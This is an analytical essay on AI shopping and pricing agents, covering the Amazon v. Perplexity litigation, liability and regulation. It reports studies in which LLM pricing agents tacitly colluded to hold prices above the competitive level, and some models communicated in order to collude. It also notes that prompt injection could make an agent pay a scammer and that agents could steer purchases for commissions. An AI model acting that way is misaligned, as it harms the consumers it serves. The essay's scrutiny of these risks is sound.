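In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues expect the biggest gains to come from easier communication between consumers and businesses. Someone might stay with a mediocre tax adviser because explaining their finances to a new one is tedious, and an agent could do the explaining. The researchers think the benefits will depend on who controls access. In an open "web of agents", any agent could deal with any business, while in "walled gardens" a few large companies would decide which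 businesses an agent could reach. Those companies could keep out fraudsters, but also take much of the gain for themselves.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect search, communication and contracting to become easier, but they warn that sellers may make their prices harder to compare. They also warn of congestion, which happens when something becomes so easy that everyone does it. Employers already face a flood of job applications written with AI, and sellers could face the same with enquiries. Many economists expected easier search on the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

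Project Deal supports the basic claim that agents can let people trade with little effort, since a short interview led to several deals per person. It provides little evidence about congestion, because the 69 agents took turns in a single channel.

The evidence on bargaining is less encouraging. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's time costs little, so it can negotiate with many sellers at once and hold out longer than a person would. But the agents tested so far have often wasted that advantage. Magentic Marketplace's agents had a first-proposal bias that led them to take the first offer, and some of the weaker agents tested by Zhu and colleagues kept haggling long after the seller had named a final price.

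In the mock-shop experiments, a product's position and a platform's label swayed the agents. This is evidence, at least for 2025 models, against Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that rational agents will resist the nudges that work on people. Sellers and platforms could learn to exploit such weaknesses without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) in which each side independently learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases and harmed consumers. A platform that supplies the agent could steer purchases more directly, unless the law imposed a duty of loyalty to the user.

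### When sellers' agents stop competing

Even an excellent buyer's agent can do little if every seller charges too much. Sellers sometimes keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, and could not communicate. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. Under one version of the instructions, the sellers' combined profit came close to what a monopolist would earn.

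A second version, which stated that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Avoiding price wars may help explain the difference, since agents with the first version wrote about it more often in their plans. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into an agent's plans, its next price tended to be higher, while sentences about undercutting tended to lower it. Each changed the price by only about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up, so this is probably just part of the explanation.

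Fish and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The agents charged an average of 1.79, which was 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. That markup is larger than the 12% that buyers in Project Deal gained from a stronger model, though the two markets are too different for more than a rough comparison.

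Other work from 2026 adds to the concern. Erlei and Meub report that Deshpande and Jacobson found signs of tacit collusion when models chose how much to produce. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

In Erlei and Meub's repeated markets, however, prices fell within a few rounds and usually ended up below those in the human experiment. Those markets had four sellers, who find it harder to keep prices up than two do, and the buyers' agents chose almost entirely on price. Fish and colleagues used a fixed formula for demand instead of shoppers, so their experiment doesn't show whether buyers' agents that compared many sellers would bring prices down.

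Tacit collusion between agents would also be hard to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its own agent is using. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

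## Amazon v. Perplexity and who answers for an agent's purchases

It is less clear who is responsible for what a shopper's agent does than for what a company's pricing agent does. The leading court case, Amazon v. Perplexity, began with a narrower dispute over whether a shop can block a customer's agent.

### From a warning to an injunction

According to the appeals court's opinion by Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's 2025 release that the company's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Comet's assistant accessed the store anyway. The main disagreement was over the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use the string to indicate that a customer had switched on an agent, which would have let Amazon block the assistant.

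Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to PPC Land's account of Amazon's complaint. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

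On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused its own. The ban was due to start on 17 March but never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

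Three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The case then went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on that.

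### Why the shopper is the one with access

The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Judge Smith reasoned roughly as follows:

1. "Whoever" means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't break this law itself.
2. Perplexity could still break it by using the tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one.
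3. Comet runs on the user's own machine. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.
4. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entering Amazon's system.
5. The person who enters is the user, with the assistant's help.

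The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also had to resolve any ambiguity in the federal law against liability, because it is mainly a criminal law. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime for using Comet.

The reasoning is weakest in its treatment of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case partly because the court had simply assumed that Power Ventures had access. That is a fair reason not to treat the case as binding on the point, but it doesn't explain why the earlier court found the assumption so natural. The district judge had called the question close.

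*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes a critic who called the injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the objection that Congress never designed the law for breaches of contract.

### What Amazon can still do

The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruled only on what access means in two statutes, on the evidence before them. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers wrongful harm. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by telling retailers that they face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

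An agent that runs on its maker's servers could get a different result. If the company's own computer logs in to Amazon and requests the pages, step 4 no longer holds. The company could still argue that it acts only on the user's instructions, but it would lack the fact that helps Comet most, which is that the requests come from the user's own computer.

Amazon can also enforce its terms of service, as the judges noted. Customers have agreed to those terms, so a customer who sends an agent may be the one breaking them. Amazon could close that customer's account even if the customer did nothing illegal. The ruling stops Amazon from using these laws against Comet, but it doesn't require any shop to let agents in, and Amazon can still build a better barrier.

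### Security against the right to choose a helper

Amazon argues that anyone who buys on a customer's behalf should do so openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Its letter to Perplexity adds that Comet's terms let Perplexity collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device. Both may be true, since the terms could permit collection that Comet doesn't carry out. Amazon also complains that the assistant doesn't offer to add items to an existing delivery and may miss the best price.

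Tests of Comet by Guardio and Trail of Bits lend some support to the security argument, but Amazon did not develop it much in court. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that it had since addressed them.

Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves, because a shop that knows an agent is visiting can watch for signs that someone has hijacked it. But a shop with its own agent, as Amazon has, could use the same information to turn away all the others.

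Perplexity replied that Amazon was attacking "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee" (Payments Dive). It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing adverts and sponsored results than about making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)). The judges partly agreed, writing that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity's reading of the law for a different reason. In their brief, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), they warn that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

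Perplexity has compared its assistant to an employee, who must act in the employer's interest and can be liable for carelessness. In court, however, Perplexity described the assistant as "mere computer software" with no intent beyond the user's directions. That description helped it win, but a shopper with a complaint would be much better off if the assistant had an employee's duties and liability.

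### Shops are deciding for themselves

On 20 September 2026, before the courts had settled the matter, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, according to Constantin. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

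Other companies have chosen differently. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). Walmart admits approved agents within limits that customers set (International Business Times, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026). American Express, a launch partner of ChatGPT Wallet, has warned customers that agents that sign in with their credentials may stop working, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

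eBay's user agreement bans bots that place orders without human review, and by November eBay had begun to stop Muse from even browsing. In some searches, Muse then sent people to other websites that copied eBay's listings, according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*. Those sites may have been harmless, but copied listings are also what a fake shop would use. A block that protects customers on eBay could therefore expose them somewhere else. It also shrinks the consideration set, and an agent that can't see Amazon or eBay can't tell its user that they are cheaper.

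### A $400 purchase from a fake shop

Suppose an agent finds a $400 television at a fake shop that looks like a well-known retailer. The user checks the item and the total, approves the order with a fingerprint, and pays by credit card.

The obvious claim, that the payment was unauthorised, fails because the user approved it, even though the shop lied. A wallet's approval record would prove this approval. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but use is unauthorised only if another person used the card without real or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

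The same law's rules on billing errors work better. Goods that never arrive, or that differ from what the seller agreed to send, count as a billing error. The user must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the user can withhold the $400 in the meantime. If nothing came, the user should get the full $400 back.

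Debit cards give the user less protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers unauthorised payments and banks' mistakes but not undelivered goods, so a user whose order never arrives depends on the card network's private dispute rules. Those rules often produce a refund, but the network can change them.

| What happens after the user approves $400 | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | Legal right to dispute the full $400 | Card network's rules |
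| A cheap trinket arrives and the user rejects it | Legal right to dispute the full $400 | Card network's rules |
| The right television arrives but doesn't suit the user | Shop's returns policy | Shop's returns policy |
| The shop takes another $600 without approval | User owes at most $50 of the $600 | User's share depends on how quickly they report it |

In the third row, the shop is genuine. An agent's bad judgement costs the user most in this case, because the billing-error rules do not cover the quality of goods the buyer has accepted.

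When a dispute succeeds, the refund normally comes from the shop through the shop's bank. If the scammer has disappeared, that bank may bear the loss. The company that made the agent pays nothing in these cases unless its own terms or a court require it to, so the card rules give it little financial reason to avoid fake shops.

The outcome is harder to predict if the agent buys without asking. If the user sets a $500 limit and the agent spends $400 at a fake shop, the payment is probably authorised, because the user gave the agent that power. If the agent spends $900, or a prompt injection makes it pay a scammer, the user has a stronger claim that the payment was unauthorised. But the definition of unauthorised use requires "a person" other than the cardholder. A bank could borrow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and argue that the agent is only a tool, so the cardholder made the payment. The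 user could answer that the scammer was the other person. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to computer-crime law, so neither side could treat it as decisive.

### Could the agent's maker be liable?

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, traditionally gives much the same answer as the Ninth Circuit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets programs form a binding contract even if no human reviewed their actions. A shopper who uses an AI agent can therefore expect to be bound by its purchases.

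The same principle applies to sellers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

This leaves a gap on the buyer's side. If a human personal shopper carelessly spent $400 at a fake shop, the customer could claim that the shopper had failed to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. They would judge the software's conduct by whether it was reasonable and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

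That principle seems right, but it would not make a company pay for every bad purchase, because a careful human can also fall for a good fake. A court would need to know roughly how often a reasonable agent fails, and failure rates in tests so far vary widely between models.

Existing law also makes small financial losses hard to recover from a developer. US courts generally don't allow negligence or product-liability claims for purely financial harm, and a company's terms usually limit what it owes. In California, developers and users of AI can no longer argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover a purely financial loss of $400.

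### Whose side the agent is on

A disloyal agent may be harder to notice than a deceived one, which at least leaves evidence. It might recommend a television because the sale earns the agent's maker a commission, and Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that the user would notice.

Human agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty. They may not take secret payments from the other side, and they need the client's consent to act with a conflict of interest. But if software is only a tool, it owes no duties, and its maker may owe only what the contract promises. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), treats loyalty as a central problem and doubts that usual remedies such as monitoring and incentives will work well on agents that act quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

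One solution is to put the duty on the company. In finance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission told registered automated investment advisers in 2017 that they owe clients the same duty as human advisers. A similar rule for shopping could ban commissions that influence what an agent picks, or allow them only with the user's informed consent.

Khan and Pozen raised a serious objection to a related idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company funded by advertising can't easily be loyal to its users, because its managers also answer to shareholders who profit from the adverts. A duty of loyalty, on their view, might make a conflicted business look respectable without changing how it earns money. This seems a better argument for restricting seller payments than for having no duty. A company that earns only from subscriptions could accept the duty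 fairly easily.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents supplied by big platforms will tend to serve the platforms, and calls for agents that users control. Such agents would still need access to shops, the issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because even a loyal agent is useless at a shop that blocks it.

### What regulators have done

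Most of the binding rules that help consumers are older than AI agents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims whatever the technology. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of promising more than it could prove, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A company that promises its agent will find the lowest price would also need evidence to support that claim.

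Unlike most Americans, shoppers in the EU and the UK have the right to return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The buyer of the unsuitable television could get a refund, though they might have to pay the postage. UK law also makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for most goods costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. That would normally cover a purchase of about $400, but the claim depends on a legal link that can be broken if another company comes between the buyer and the seller.

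Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. These powers apply equally to businesses that use AI.

EU law already bans search results that hide whether sellers paid for placement. In the United States, FTC staff told search engines in 2013 guidance that paid results should be clearly distinguishable, including when a voice assistant reads them out. Such guidance indicates how the agency may apply the law but does not create a new duty. Disclosure also works less well as people delegate more, because someone who never sees the results will not see the label.

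The Digital Fairness Act is still further from helping anyone. The European Commission consulted on manipulative design, unfair personalisation and hard-to-cancel subscriptions for the act in 2025, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could bind any company.

Consumer Reports has taken a more practical approach with Loyal Agents, a project it runs with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab on how to build and evaluate agents that act in the consumer's interest. The project's standards would be voluntary, but a regulator or court that wanted to know what a loyal agent should do would need something like them.
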